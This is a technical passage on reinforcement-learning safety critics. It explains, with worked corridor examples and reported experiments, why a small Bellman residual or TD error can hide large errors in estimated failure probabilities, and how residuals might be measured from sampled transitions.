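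$N(s)$ is usually unknown. It satisfies its own recursion, $N(s) = 1 + \mathbb{E}[N(s')]$, so learning it by bootstrapping again leaves open how large an error a small residual can hide. Bertsekas remarks that such step counts are easy to compute or approximate only when a problem has special structure. Discounting provides that structure, but the resulting guarantee applies to the discounted failure value rather than the failure probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, residuals of at most 0.0001 put the estimate at position 30 within 0.01 of the discounted failure value of 0.014, while the failure probability there is 0.70.

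A fixed horizon also makes the bound easy to compute. *CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026) proves such a bound for a system that decides when to stop collecting observations and classify a signal. With $h$ observations still available, the error is at most the sum of the largest residuals at each of the $h$ stages. The same argument applies to a critic that estimates the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the largest residual is 0.001 at each of 100 stages, the estimate can be off by up to 0.1.

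Yu's measurements suggest that such a bound can be loose in practice. On held-out recordings of engine noise, the mean absolute residual ranged from 0.0026 to 0.011, depending on the settings. Summing the smallest of these values over 44 stages gives about 0.12. At the settings with that many stages, the system achieved average costs of 0.09 and 0.15, so the guaranteed error would be about as large as the quantity that the system estimates. The actual bound is larger still, because it uses the largest residual at each stage rather than the mean.

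### Two false critics in the corridor

Two critics with the same amount of error can have quite different residuals. Both critics in this example have the correct values at the two ends of the corridor.

The halving critic outputs half the true failure probability at every position from 1 to 99. At position 30 it estimates 0.35 instead of 0.70. Halving all the values on a straight line gives another straight line, so the estimate at every position from 2 to 99 is still the average of the neighbouring estimates, and the residual there is exactly zero. The only nonzero residual is at position 1, next to the failure. The critic outputs 0.495 there, but the neighbouring values are 1 and 0.49, which average 0.745, so the residual is −0.25.

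That one residual accounts for the error at every position. A walker who starts at position $k$ visits position 1 an average of $2(1 - k/100)$ times before the walk ends. Multiplying this by the residual, −0.25, gives a value error of $-\tfrac12(1 - k/100)$, which is half the true probability in magnitude. From position 30, the walker visits position 1 an average of 1.4 times, so the error is 1.4 × −0.25 = −0.35.

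Scaling by any other factor has the same effect. Even a critic that outputs 0 at every position except the failure has a residual of 0 at 98 of the 99 positions and −0.5 at position 1. If the recorded data never include a step from position 1, perhaps because a filter keeps the walker away from it, checking those data will reveal no inconsistency in either critic.

The squaring critic outputs the square of the true failure probability. Let $x = 1 - k/100$ be the true probability at position $k$. The neighbours' true probabilities are $x + 0.01$ and $x - 0.01$, and the average of their squares is $x^2 + 0.0001$. The residual is therefore

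$$x^2 - (x^2 + 0.0001) = -0.0001$$

at every position from 1 to 99. No position stands out, and a residual this small would look like ordinary approximation error in a neural network.

The walker takes $k(100-k)$ steps on average to reach an end from position $k$, and each step contributes −0.0001 to the value error. From position 90, the average is 900 steps and the error is −0.09, so the critic estimates a failure probability of 1% instead of 10%. The error is largest at position 50, where the average is 2,500 steps, the error is −0.25, and the estimate is 25% instead of 50%. Because the residual is the same everywhere, the bound $N(s)\max|\delta|$ is exact for this critic.

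These errors can make a filter allow positions much riskier than its threshold. With a correct critic, a filter that blocks positions with an estimated risk above 5% would allow only positions from 95 upwards. With the squaring critic, it allows positions from 78 upwards, and at 78 the estimate is 4.84% while the true risk is 22%. With the halving critic, it allows positions from 90 upwards, with a true risk of up to 10%.

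No fixed tolerance for the residual is strict enough for every task, because a longer corridor shrinks the squaring critic's residual without reducing its error. With 1,000 steps from end to end instead of 100, the residual is only −0.000001, but the critic's estimate in the middle is still 25% when the true probability is 50%. The error stays this large because the residual accumulates over a walk that takes 250,000 steps on average from there.

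### How long horizons amplify small residuals

How quickly residuals add up depends on their signs. Xu and colleagues model the residuals along a deterministic chain as random noise with mean zero and only weak correlation between steps. The typical error at the start of the chain grows with the square root of the chain's length, because positive and negative residuals partly cancel. If all residuals have the same sign and similar size, the error grows in proportion to the length. Over 2,500 steps, residuals of size 0.0001 typically add up to about 0.005 if their signs are random and independent, but to 0.25 if their signs are all the same. Xu and colleagues note that a systematic bias, such as one that shrinks every value towards zero, gives the residuals a constant sign. With discounting, the error levels off after about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps in both cases.

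*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured how error accumulates in a simulated combination lock. The lock is a long row of states. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end, so the true values are easy to calculate. Park and colleagues trained two versions of the same algorithm on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One used one-step targets, and the other used 64-step targets, which need far fewer successive updates to carry information back from the end.

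The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The critic in the lock example estimates a cost rather than a failure probability, but the same algebra describes how errors accumulate. The result is direct evidence that an accurate critic and an inaccurate one can have similar TD errors during training.

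In a modified version of the lock, Xu and colleagues found that the error of one-step learning grew by three orders of magnitude between 512 and 4,096 states. A chain eight times as long should increase the error at most eightfold if the residuals keep the same size and pattern of signs. The accumulation formula alone therefore does not explain this result, and the residuals probably grew too.

The problem also arises without neural networks or noisy data. Probabilistic model checkers are programs that compute the probability of reaching a given state in a fully specified model, without discounting. Many use value iteration, which starts with an estimate of 0 outside the target and applies the Bellman operator repeatedly until the estimates barely change between rounds. That change is the Bellman residual of the previous estimates with the sign reversed, so these programs use a small residual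 as evidence of a small error.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a small example where the correct probability of reaching the target is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both returned 0.7248, an error more than 25,000 times the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 brought the answer to 0.7497, which was still off by 30,000 times the new tolerance. Value iteration from 0 approaches the answer from below, so if the target had been a failure state, the programs would have understated the risk.

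*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every implementation, not just these two, had relied on a best-effort stopping rule until a few years earlier, when researchers found one with a guarantee for such probabilities. The new rule computes a second sequence of estimates, which approaches the answer from above, and stops when the two sequences are close. It therefore checks a direct bound on the error instead of the size of the residual.

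### What each summary statistic misses

A critic for a real robot has too many states for anyone to inspect every residual, so engineers have to rely on summary statistics. The table compares the two false critics with the zigzag critic, whose error never exceeds one percentage point. The averages weight positions 1 to 99 equally.

| | Halving critic | Squaring critic | Zigzag critic |
|---|---|---|---|
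| Positions with a residual below 0.001 in size | 98 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mean absolute residual | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Largest absolute residual | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Largest absolute residual × 2,500 steps | 625 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Largest absolute value error | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Highest true risk allowed by a 5% threshold | 10% | 22% | 6% |

The share of consistent states and the mean residual are both better for the two false critics than for the accurate one. The halving critic has one serious inconsistency, at position 1, but the mean combines it with 98 positions that have none. Weighting positions by how often the walker visits them lowers the mean further. On average, a walk from position 50 lasts 2,500 steps and only one of them starts at position 1, so the mean absolute residual per step is 0.0001.

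Squaring the residuals before averaging gives more weight to large ones, but a small average can still hide a large error. The halving critic has a root mean square residual of 0.025 and a root mean square value error of 0.29. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, gives the general bound for discounted problems. When the residual and the error are both root mean squares, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows to $\sqrt{K}/(1-\gamma)$. The concentration coefficient $K$ is large when the policy can move with high probability into a state that has little weight in the average. With a million equally weighted states and at least one certain transition, $K$ is a million. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound then allows an error up to 100,000 times the residual.

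The largest residual is enough to detect the halving critic's error, provided that the check includes position 1. By the same measure, however, the squaring critic looks by far the best of the three. Multiplying the largest residual by the expected number of steps corrects this by giving an upper bound on the error. For the squaring critic, the bound is 0.0001 × 2,500 = 0.25, which equals its true maximum error. For the other two critics, the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative, because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point throughout the corridor, the largest residual would have to be below 0.000004. The zigzag critic is that accurate with residuals 5,000 times larger.

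Without discounting, the value error at the start of an episode equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the mean signed residual per step, with each state weighted by its expected visits. From position 50, this mean is −0.0001 for both false critics, and multiplying it by the expected 2,500 steps gives the correct error of −0.25. Fujimoto and colleagues also note that on-policy data are enough to compute the exact value error from the residuals.

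With recorded transitions, however, each TD error is one estimate minus the next. When an engineer adds the errors over a complete episode, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the starting estimate minus the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a safe exit). For the squaring critic at position 50, the sum is −0.75 if the walker fails and +0.25 if it exits safely. The average is −0.25, but the engineer could have found that by counting failures.

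## Can the residual be measured from sampled transitions?

A log records only one successor for each visit to a state, so an engineer can compute TD errors from it but not residuals. Averaging the TD errors from many visits to the same state gives an unbiased estimate of that state's residual. To score the whole critic, engineers usually square each TD error before averaging, because signed errors from different states can cancel. Squaring also adds the variance of the TD errors at each state, which does not measure consistency.

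### What squaring adds

Let $D = \hat p(s) - \gamma\,\hat p(s')$ be the TD error of one transition from a state $s$ where the episode continues. The mean of any squared random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The mean of $D$ is the residual, and $\hat p(s)$ does not vary while $s$ is fixed, so all the variance comes from the target:

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid s] = \delta(s)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\hat p(s') \mid s\right).$$

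*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the same decomposition for a related Bellman equation and notes that the variance term does not vanish with more data. When transitions are random, even the correct critic has a nonzero loss, because the risk changes from one step to the next.

The term disappears if every state has only one successor. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore chose deterministic simulated robots and deterministic policies, so that the TD error equals the residual. But wherever the failure probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, whether failure occurs still depends on chance, and this randomness contributes to the squared TD error.

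*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that in ordinary regression, the noise in a fixed set of labels is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest squared error is still the best one. But a critic's targets contain its own estimates, so the noise depends on the critic. A critic can therefore lower its squared error by making its estimates for the possible successor states more alike, whether or not that makes them more accurate.

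In the corridor, the correct critic has a TD error of +0.01 or −0.01 at every step, so its mean squared TD error is 0.0001 at every position, all of it variance. The squaring critic, which outputs the square of the true failure probability, estimates 0.01 at position 90 and 0.0121 and 0.0081 at the two neighbouring positions. Its TD errors at position 90 are −0.0021 and +0.0019, with a mean square of about 0.000004. This is about 25 times lower than the correct critic's mean squared error, even though the squaring critic's estimate is a tenth of the true probability. The squared residual makes up about 0.25% of the squaring critic's mean squared TD error, and the rest is variance.

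The comparison depends on which positions the walker visits, so the next table gives the total squared TD error over a complete walk from position 50, which lasts 2,500 steps on average. The last row shows the critic with the lowest possible expected total on such walks.

| Critic | Estimate at position 90 (true risk 10%) | Squared TD errors per walk | Part due to residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.250 | 0 |
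| 50% at every position from 1 to 99 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Half the true probability | 5% | 0.190 | 0.063 |
| Square of the true probability | 1% | 0.292 | 0.00003 |
| Lowest possible total | 36% | 0.085 | 0.007 |

Over whole walks, the squaring critic loses its advantage because its estimates change steeply near the failure. The halving critic still has a lower squared TD error than the correct critic, and a critic that ignores the walker's position ties with the correct one. In the last row, the critic's estimates are nearly level in the middle of the corridor, where the walker spends most of its time, and change sharply near the ends, which the walker seldom visits. This critic estimates the risk as 36% at position 90, where the true risk is 10%, and as 64% at position 10, where the true risk is 90%. An algorithm that minimised the squared TD error directly would converge to these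 values even with unlimited data.

### How many visits one state needs

An engineer can avoid the variance term by averaging the signed TD errors at one state and squaring afterwards, if at all. This requires many visits. At position 90, the squaring critic's TD errors have a standard deviation of 0.002 and a mean of −0.0001. After $n$ visits, the standard error of their average is $0.002/\sqrt{n}$. For the residual to lie two standard errors from zero, the standard error has to be 0.00005, which takes

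$$n = \left(\frac{0.002}{0.00005}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

visits to that one position. Even then the engineer would miss the residual about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to exceed it. Reliable detection would take about 6,400 visits. At position 50, where the critic's estimates change more from step to step, the two-standard-error figure is 40,000.

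Walks from position 50 pass through position 90 ten times on average, so collecting 1,600 visits takes about 160 complete walks. By comparison, about 45 walks from position 90 are enough to separate a failure rate of 10% from an estimate of 1% by two standard errors. Counting failures also shows how wrong the estimate is, while the residual of −0.0001 shows only that the critic's estimates are inconsistent.

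The number of visits needed grows with the horizon. If the corridor were 1,000 steps long, the TD errors at the corresponding position would be ten times smaller but the residual would be 100 times smaller, so the engineer would need 160,000 visits. A real robot with continuous joint angles and speeds may never return to exactly the same state, which leaves only one TD error per state.

### Two successors of the same state

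Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed a way to estimate the squared residual without the variance term. It uses two successors, drawn independently from the same state, and multiplies their TD errors instead of squaring one of them. Because the draws are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_1 D_2 \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[D_1 \mid s]\;\mathbb{E}[D_2 \mid s] = \delta(s)^2.$$

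For the squaring critic at position 90, the product is 0.00000441 if both steps go left, 0.00000361 if both go right, and −0.00000399 if they differ. These average to 0.00000001, which is the squared residual. The need for a second successor is called the double-sampling problem.

Double sampling removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. In this example, each product is about 400 times larger in magnitude than the average it estimates, so separating that average from zero by two standard errors would take roughly 640,000 pairs. With that many draws from one state, averaging the TD errors before squaring would be far more efficient. Products are useful when an engineer has only two draws from each of many states and wants the mean squared residual over all of them.

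If the critic takes an action as input and the engineer knows the policy's action probabilities, the engineer can average the critic's estimates over all possible next actions instead of drawing a second action. The engineer then needs a second draw only for randomness in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a slipping foot.

The most direct source of a second successor is a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue from it again. Logs can't replace it, because *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) notes that two samples from the same state rarely occur in data from natural environments. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) ranks a simulator that returns two independent successors as the strongest requirement among the methods it compares. The result also describes the simulator rather than the real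 environment, so it will miss slips on wet floors if the simulator's floor is never wet.

A resettable simulator also makes the single-state check quick. Testing consistency at position 90 with the 1,600 draws takes 1,600 steps, while measuring the failure probability itself with 45 complete walks from there takes about 40,000.

### A second learned function

For engineers who have only logs, Jiang and Xie describe a remedy that András Antos and colleagues published in 2008. Alongside the critic, the engineer trains a second function $g$ to predict the target from the state. The best possible prediction is the average target, and its remaining squared error is exactly the variance term. Subtracting this error from the critic's own mean squared TD error leaves the squared residual:

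$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p(s) - \gamma \hat p(s'))^2\right] - \min_g\, \mathbb{E}\left[(g(s) - \gamma \hat p(s'))^2\right].$$

At position 90, the best prediction of the squaring critic's target is 0.0101, with a mean squared error of 0.00000400. The critic's own mean squared error is 0.00000401, which is again higher by 0.00000001.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well $g$ fits the average target. If $g$ is too simple to represent that target, its error is too large and the difference understates the residual. In the worst case, $g$ has the same limitations as the critic and can do no better than copy it, so the difference is zero even if the critic is inconsistent. If $g$ is so flexible that it memorises the individual targets, its error on the transitions used to fit it falls to zero, and the difference there equals the ordinary squared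 TD error. Computing the errors on held-out transitions guards against memorising but not against a $g$ that is too simple.

Jiang and Xie's guarantee requires that $g$ can represent the average targets of every critic considered. The error of the estimated mean squared residual then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of transitions. For estimates between 0 and 1, a worst-case guarantee of this form would require on the order of 100 million transitions or more to resolve a squared residual of 0.00000001.

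This method is harder to use for training a critic than for checking one. In training, the critic is adjusted to minimise a difference while $g$ is adjusted to maximise it, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* describes the minimisation over the critic as generally nonconvex for nonlinear models such as neural networks. In a check, the critic is fixed, so fitting $g$ is an ordinary regression.

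### Averaging over similar states

The engineer can also pool visits to similar states, treating them as visits to a single state. If positions 86 to 94 are pooled, about 190 visits to each are enough to detect the squaring critic's residual, instead of 1,600 to position 90 alone. This works because the residual is the same at all nine positions. But pooling can also hide an inconsistency. The critic that is wrong only at position 30 has a residual of −0.20 there and +0.10 at each neighbour, so the average over the three positions is zero.

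In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu and Ying (2019) approximate the missing second sample with randomness from later in the same trajectory. In the corridor, the coin toss that decides the walker's step from position 91 could serve as a second toss at position 90, because the coin is fair at both. They show that training with this borrowed randomness stays close to training with two true samples when the transition probabilities change slowly from state to state. The condition fails where these probabilities change abruptly, as they often do near failures. At the edge of an icy patch, for example, a car's next movement on ice is little evidence of how it could have moved on dry road.

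### When different states look the same

All these methods assume that the engineer can tell which state the agent was in. If the engineer cannot, the Bellman residual may be impossible to determine from any amount of data. Fujimoto and colleagues cite this result from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, where Sutton and Barto describe the residual as "not learnable".

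For example, suppose a robot carries crates up a ramp. Halfway up, it either skids, and then always falls, or grips, and then always exits safely. In one world, all crates are identical and the robot is equally likely to skid or grip on each attempt. In another, half the crates are heavy and always cause a skid, while the light ones never do, but the robot's camera cannot show their weight. The recorded images have the same statistics in both worlds.

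A critic that relies on the camera estimates 0.5 at the foot of the ramp, 1 during a skid and 0 when the robot grips. If the crates are identical, all its residuals are zero. If their weights differ, the foot of the ramp is two states, with a residual of −0.5 for heavy crates and +0.5 for light ones. The mean squared residual there could therefore be either 0 or 0.25 for the same critic and the same log.

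Even the critic with the smallest total squared residual differs between the two worlds. With identical crates, it is the one just described. With hidden weights, it outputs 0.75 during a skid and 0.25 when the robot grips, because two moderate residuals have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. It therefore gives a skidding robot a 25% chance of staying up, although that robot is certain to fall. By contrast, the best estimate at the foot of the ramp is 0.5 in both worlds for anyone who can't see the weight, and the engineer can find it by counting falls.

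The remedies also give different results here. A simulator that restores the full state, including the crate's weight, would reveal the residuals of −0.5 and +0.5. A second function that receives only the camera image would predict the average target, 0.5, and so give a residual of zero. An engineer could weigh the crates to resolve the ambiguity, but a robot's full state may include worn motors and other people's intentions, which no sensor records. The same problem arises if the log stores only a compressed summary of each state.

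### Why the training loss is a different number

Most training programs display a loss that looks like a mean squared Bellman residual. It usually takes its targets from the delayed copy of the network, however, which stays frozen between updates. Writing $\bar p$ for the frozen copy, the expected loss at a state is

$$\left(\hat p(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar p(s')]\right)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\bar p(s')\right).$$

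Kang shows that computing the targets with a frozen copy of the critic helps training. The variance term then depends only on the frozen copy, so training cannot reduce it by flattening the current critic's estimates. Each round of training becomes an ordinary regression towards fixed targets and does not need double sampling.

The displayed loss still contains the variance, and its first term measures the current critic's distance from the frozen copy's targets rather than from its own targets. Suppose the frozen copy is the squaring critic and the current critic fits the frozen copy's targets perfectly. The first term is then zero, and the loss is at its minimum. The fit has raised every estimate by 0.0001, so the estimate at position 90 is 0.0101 instead of 0.01, which is still about ten times too small. Because all the estimates rose equally, the residuals away from the ends are still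 −0.0001.

The loss can also rise while the critic improves. If further rounds replaced the squaring critic with the correct one, the loss at position 90 would rise from 0.000004 to 0.0001. An engineer who stopped training when the loss at that position was lowest would keep the worse critic.

To get the current critic's TD errors, the engineer has to recompute both estimates with the current network, preferably on transitions not used in training. These errors still include the variance, so they need one of the remedies above. Fujimoto and colleagues found that in their deterministic tasks, where the variance is absent, the frozen-target loss was no more closely related to the value error than the Bellman residual was.

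## Do low Bellman error and accurate values go together in experiments?

Fujimoto and colleagues used deterministic tasks, so they could compare the residual itself (which they call the "Bellman error") with the value error. Critics with lower residuals were often less accurate. With off-policy data, the residual could be close to zero while the values were badly wrong. These critics predicted rewards rather than failures, so the results are limited evidence about safety critics.

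### Three ways to train the same critic

The experiments used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Each robot had an expert policy that earned high rewards after 3 million steps of training. The critic estimated the discounted sum of future rewards under this expert for a given state and action, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Each critic learned from a million transitions collected by the expert at a noise level between 0, which gives on-policy data, and 0.5. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, the robot took a random action 30% of the time. Otherwise it took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1.

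To find the true value of a recorded state and action, Fujimoto and colleagues reset the simulator to that point and ran the expert for 1,000 steps. One run was enough because neither the simulator nor the expert is random. They divided the average absolute error in the value estimates by the average true value for that robot, so a value error of 0.10 means the estimates were off by 10% of a typical value.

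They compared three training methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the squared difference between a state's estimate and its target by changing both the state's estimate and the successor's.
- Fitted Q-evaluation, which resembles the usual training of safety critics, takes the target from a delayed copy of the network, so each update changes only the state's own estimate.
- Monte Carlo regression doesn't use the Bellman equation. It fits each estimate to the discounted sum of rewards that followed in the data.

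Suppose the data contain a single step, from a state with an estimated value of 0.50 to one with an estimated value of 0.70, and the true value of both is 0.70. Without discounting or rewards, residual minimisation pulls the two estimates together until both are 0.60. Fitted evaluation keeps the second estimate at 0.70 and raises the first to match it. Both methods reduce the residual to zero, but residual minimisation makes the correct second estimate wrong. Fitted evaluation, however, would copy the second estimate even if that estimate were wrong.

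### Results with on-policy data

With on-policy data, residual minimisation generally had the lowest mean squared residual, followed by fitted evaluation and then Monte Carlo regression. But residual minimisation typically had the highest value error. This pattern persisted when Fujimoto and colleagues used 50,000 transitions instead of a million, trained ten times longer, or measured both errors in the same way. The next table gives the results for the two methods that use the Bellman equation, with on-policy data and with the noisiest data.

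| Robot and noise level | Residual minimisation: mean squared residual | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted evaluation: mean squared residual | Fitted evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d, 0 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.05 | <0.01 |
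| Walker2d, 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant, 0 | 2.54 | 0.16 | 37.95 | 0.11 |
| Ant, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid, 0 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With on-policy data, both methods were fairly accurate, and the residual was misleading mainly when used to choose between them. On Humanoid, fitted evaluation had about 40 times the other method's mean squared residual but a third of its value error. Hopper was an exception, because fitted evaluation was better on both measures.

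To test whether cancelling errors could explain the mismatch, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps and treated its last step as the end of the episode. No relevant transition was missing, so only the correct values had zero residuals everywhere. On HalfCheetah, the critic trained by residual minimisation had an average absolute residual of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39, in the original reward units. The critic trained by Monte Carlo regression had a higher residual, 2.76, but a much lower value error, 2.75.

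Across the five robots, the average value error was 38 to 77 times the average residual for residual minimisation, 0.9 to 12 times for fitted evaluation and 0.7 to 1.5 times for Monte Carlo regression. The theoretical limits on this ratio at this discount factor are about 0.5 and 100, so trained networks came close to both. Plots of the errors along each trajectory showed long stretches where neighbouring states had errors of similar size and the same sign, and such errors cancel in the residual. The residual could still rank the methods correctly. On Ant, Monte Carlo regression had the lowest residual and value error, and residual minimisation had the highest of both.

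### Results when transitions are missing

Off-policy data made the mismatch between Bellman error and value error much worse. On Humanoid, residual minimisation's mean squared residual fell from 1.11 with on-policy data to 0.07 at the highest noise level, but its value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63. At that noise level, fitted evaluation had a mean squared residual of 483.69 but a value error of 0.10. Fitted evaluation was more accurate than residual minimisation on every off-policy dataset.

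The average true value for Humanoid is about 571, so residual minimisation's average value error at the highest noise level was about 360. Its root mean square residual was 0.26. The value error was therefore more than 1,000 times the residual, far above the limit of 100 times that applies with on-policy data. Fitted evaluation had a larger root mean square residual, 22, but a smaller average value error, 57.

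The limit doesn't apply because the off-policy data omit transitions that the expert would experience. Suppose a noisy action takes the robot to a new state. The target for that step uses the estimate for the expert's next action, but the robot takes a noisy action instead, so the data never show what follows the expert's action in that state. Residual minimisation can give this unseen action whatever estimate makes the recorded step look consistent.

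Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the evaluated policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to one missing from the data, infinitely many wrong critics have a residual of exactly zero on every recorded pair. The proof uses the fact that the value error is a discounted sum of the residuals along the policy's path. The data don't constrain the residual at a missing pair, so that residual can take any value and produce a value error of any size at recorded pairs that lead to it.

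Their example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The data contain only the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$. For any number $C$, a critic with

$$\hat Q(s_0) = C, \qquad \hat Q(s_1) = C/\gamma$$

has a residual of $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$ on that step and a value error of $C$ at $s_0$. The reverse is also possible. A critic with $\hat Q(s_0) = 0$ and $\hat Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$ is exactly right at $s_0$, but its residual there is $C$.

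The same can happen in the corridor even if the log contains plenty of failures and safe exits. Suppose a fault deletes every step that starts at position 60, where the true failure probability is 0.40. The critic can then assign any value $v$ to position 60 and still have zero residuals at the other 98 positions, if its values follow one straight line from 1 to $v$ and another from $v$ to 0. Its estimate at position 30 is $(1+v)/2$, which is 0.70 if $v$ is correct, 0.50 if $v$ is 0 and 1 if $v$ is 1. Restricting the output to between 0 and 1 only bounds the error.

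*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. The evaluated policy replaces the engine at high mileage, but the data never include that choice. If the value estimate for that choice is 10 units too high, the three recorded choices can still have zero Bellman residuals, apart from rounding, even though their estimates are 7.4 to 9.0 units too high. Their true values are between 4.1 and 5.3.

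Fitted evaluation faces the same gaps, but it doesn't change the target to fit the recorded step. If the network generalises well from similar states and actions, the target for an unseen action may be roughly right. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an exact update reduces the largest value error in the data if that error is larger than the largest average error in the targets after discounting. Nothing guarantees that this condition holds. In their HalfCheetah experiments, fitted evaluation diverged in several runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and they excluded those runs from the results.

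Residual minimisation failed in a more predictable way. Its estimates tended towards 0 and were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy that collected the data than to the expert's value. On the noisiest data, it gave about the same value for a weaker policy as for the expert, so its estimates largely no longer depended on the policy being evaluated. A safety critic with a similar bias towards 0 would underestimate the probability of failure.

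### When the residual ranks critics correctly

The residual was more useful for comparing critics trained by the same method. For each robot and method, Fujimoto and colleagues tested 60 critics, trained at various noise levels, on new on-policy data. The correlation between the residual and the value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimisation. For fitted evaluation, it was 0.72 to 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on Humanoid. The figures for fitted evaluation exclude the 30% of critics with the highest residuals, so they may not apply to critics that fail badly.

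They suggest that critics trained by one method tend to have similar biases. The corridor example shows how this would explain the result. A critic that outputs 90% of the true failure probability has a mean absolute residual of 0.0005 and a mean value error of 0.05. Both numbers are five times as large for the halving critic, so ranking the two by residual gives the correct order. But the squaring critic has a mean residual of 0.0001 and a mean value error of 0.17. Its errors follow a different pattern, so its residual can't be compared with those of the other two.

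The test data have to be on-policy too. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested the same critics on data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation for residual minimisation became negative on all five robots (−0.46 to −0.83), meaning that the more consistent critics were usually less accurate. For fitted evaluation, it ranged from −0.90 to 0.85, depending on the robot. An engineer with only off-policy data would not know which of these cases applies.

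*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites a similar 2017 finding by Matthieu Geist and colleagues, who studied choosing good policies rather than evaluating a given one. They found that the residual can be a poor guide for choosing a policy unless the data come from the states that the best policy visits.

In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) defended using the Bellman residual to choose among trained critics. They argued that earlier studies had estimated it badly, used data with too little variety, or compared critics whose residuals were all too high. Their method uses a second network to predict the average target, and compares that prediction with the critic's output on held-out data.

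They proved that the root mean square value error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \eta}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the estimated root mean square residual, $\eta$ is the largest error in that estimate, and $\psi$ is the smallest probability of any state and action in the data. If the data can never include some state and action, $\psi$ is zero and the bound disappears, which is consistent with the result on missing transitions.

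In their experiments, the method chose good critics for tasks ranging from healthcare problems to Atari games, while some competing methods did no better than chance on certain tasks. When they grouped critics by mean squared residual, policies from the groups with lower residuals earned returns closer to the best possible. These results support using the residual to choose policies, but a critic can lead to good actions without accurate values. The method applies mainly to tasks with a limited set of actions, so it would not suit most robots. Fujimoto and colleagues used deterministic tasks, which let them compute the residual exactly, so poor estimation of it can't explain their results.

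*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) compares ways to choose the most accurate of several critics, using reference values for the evaluated policies. On the main set of simulated Hopper tasks, choosing the critic with the lowest squared TD error gave an average error of 6.75 in the policy's value, compared with 1.78 for the paper's own method. When the data covered the policy's behaviour poorly, the errors were 12.02 and 5.26, respectively.

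Their method also relies on the Bellman equation. It multiplies each TD error by the difference between two critics' estimates for the current state, instead of squaring the error, and averages the products. Because this difference doesn't depend on which successor the environment draws, the random part of the TD error averages out. The ideal multiplier would be the value error, and the difference between a wrong critic and an accurate one approximates this error.

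On walks from position 50 in the corridor, the halving critic has a lower total squared TD error than the correct critic. Its only nonzero residual is −0.25 at position 1, where its estimate is 0.495 lower than the correct critic's. Multiplying −0.25 by −0.495 gives about +0.124, which is the halving critic's average score per walk because a walk visits position 1 once on average. The correct critic's average score is zero because all its residuals are zero, so this comparison selects the correct critic. The full method compares every pair of critics and subtracts a penalty that limits the influence of inaccurate ones.

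The method of van der Laan and colleagues can only choose from the critics it is given, so the estimates of even the best critic may still be inaccurate. On a larger benchmark with four simulated robots, the method's choices had an average error of about 60% of the range of policy values. Squared TD error again led to the worst choices, with an average error of 73%.

### Tasks with known true values

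The economics survey also repeated the comparison between residual minimisation and fitted evaluation, using a model of economic growth. In each period, the agent decides how much capital to keep for the next one, and productivity changes at random. The true values are known because the model is small enough to solve. The 2,000 transitions in the data covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible state-action pairs.

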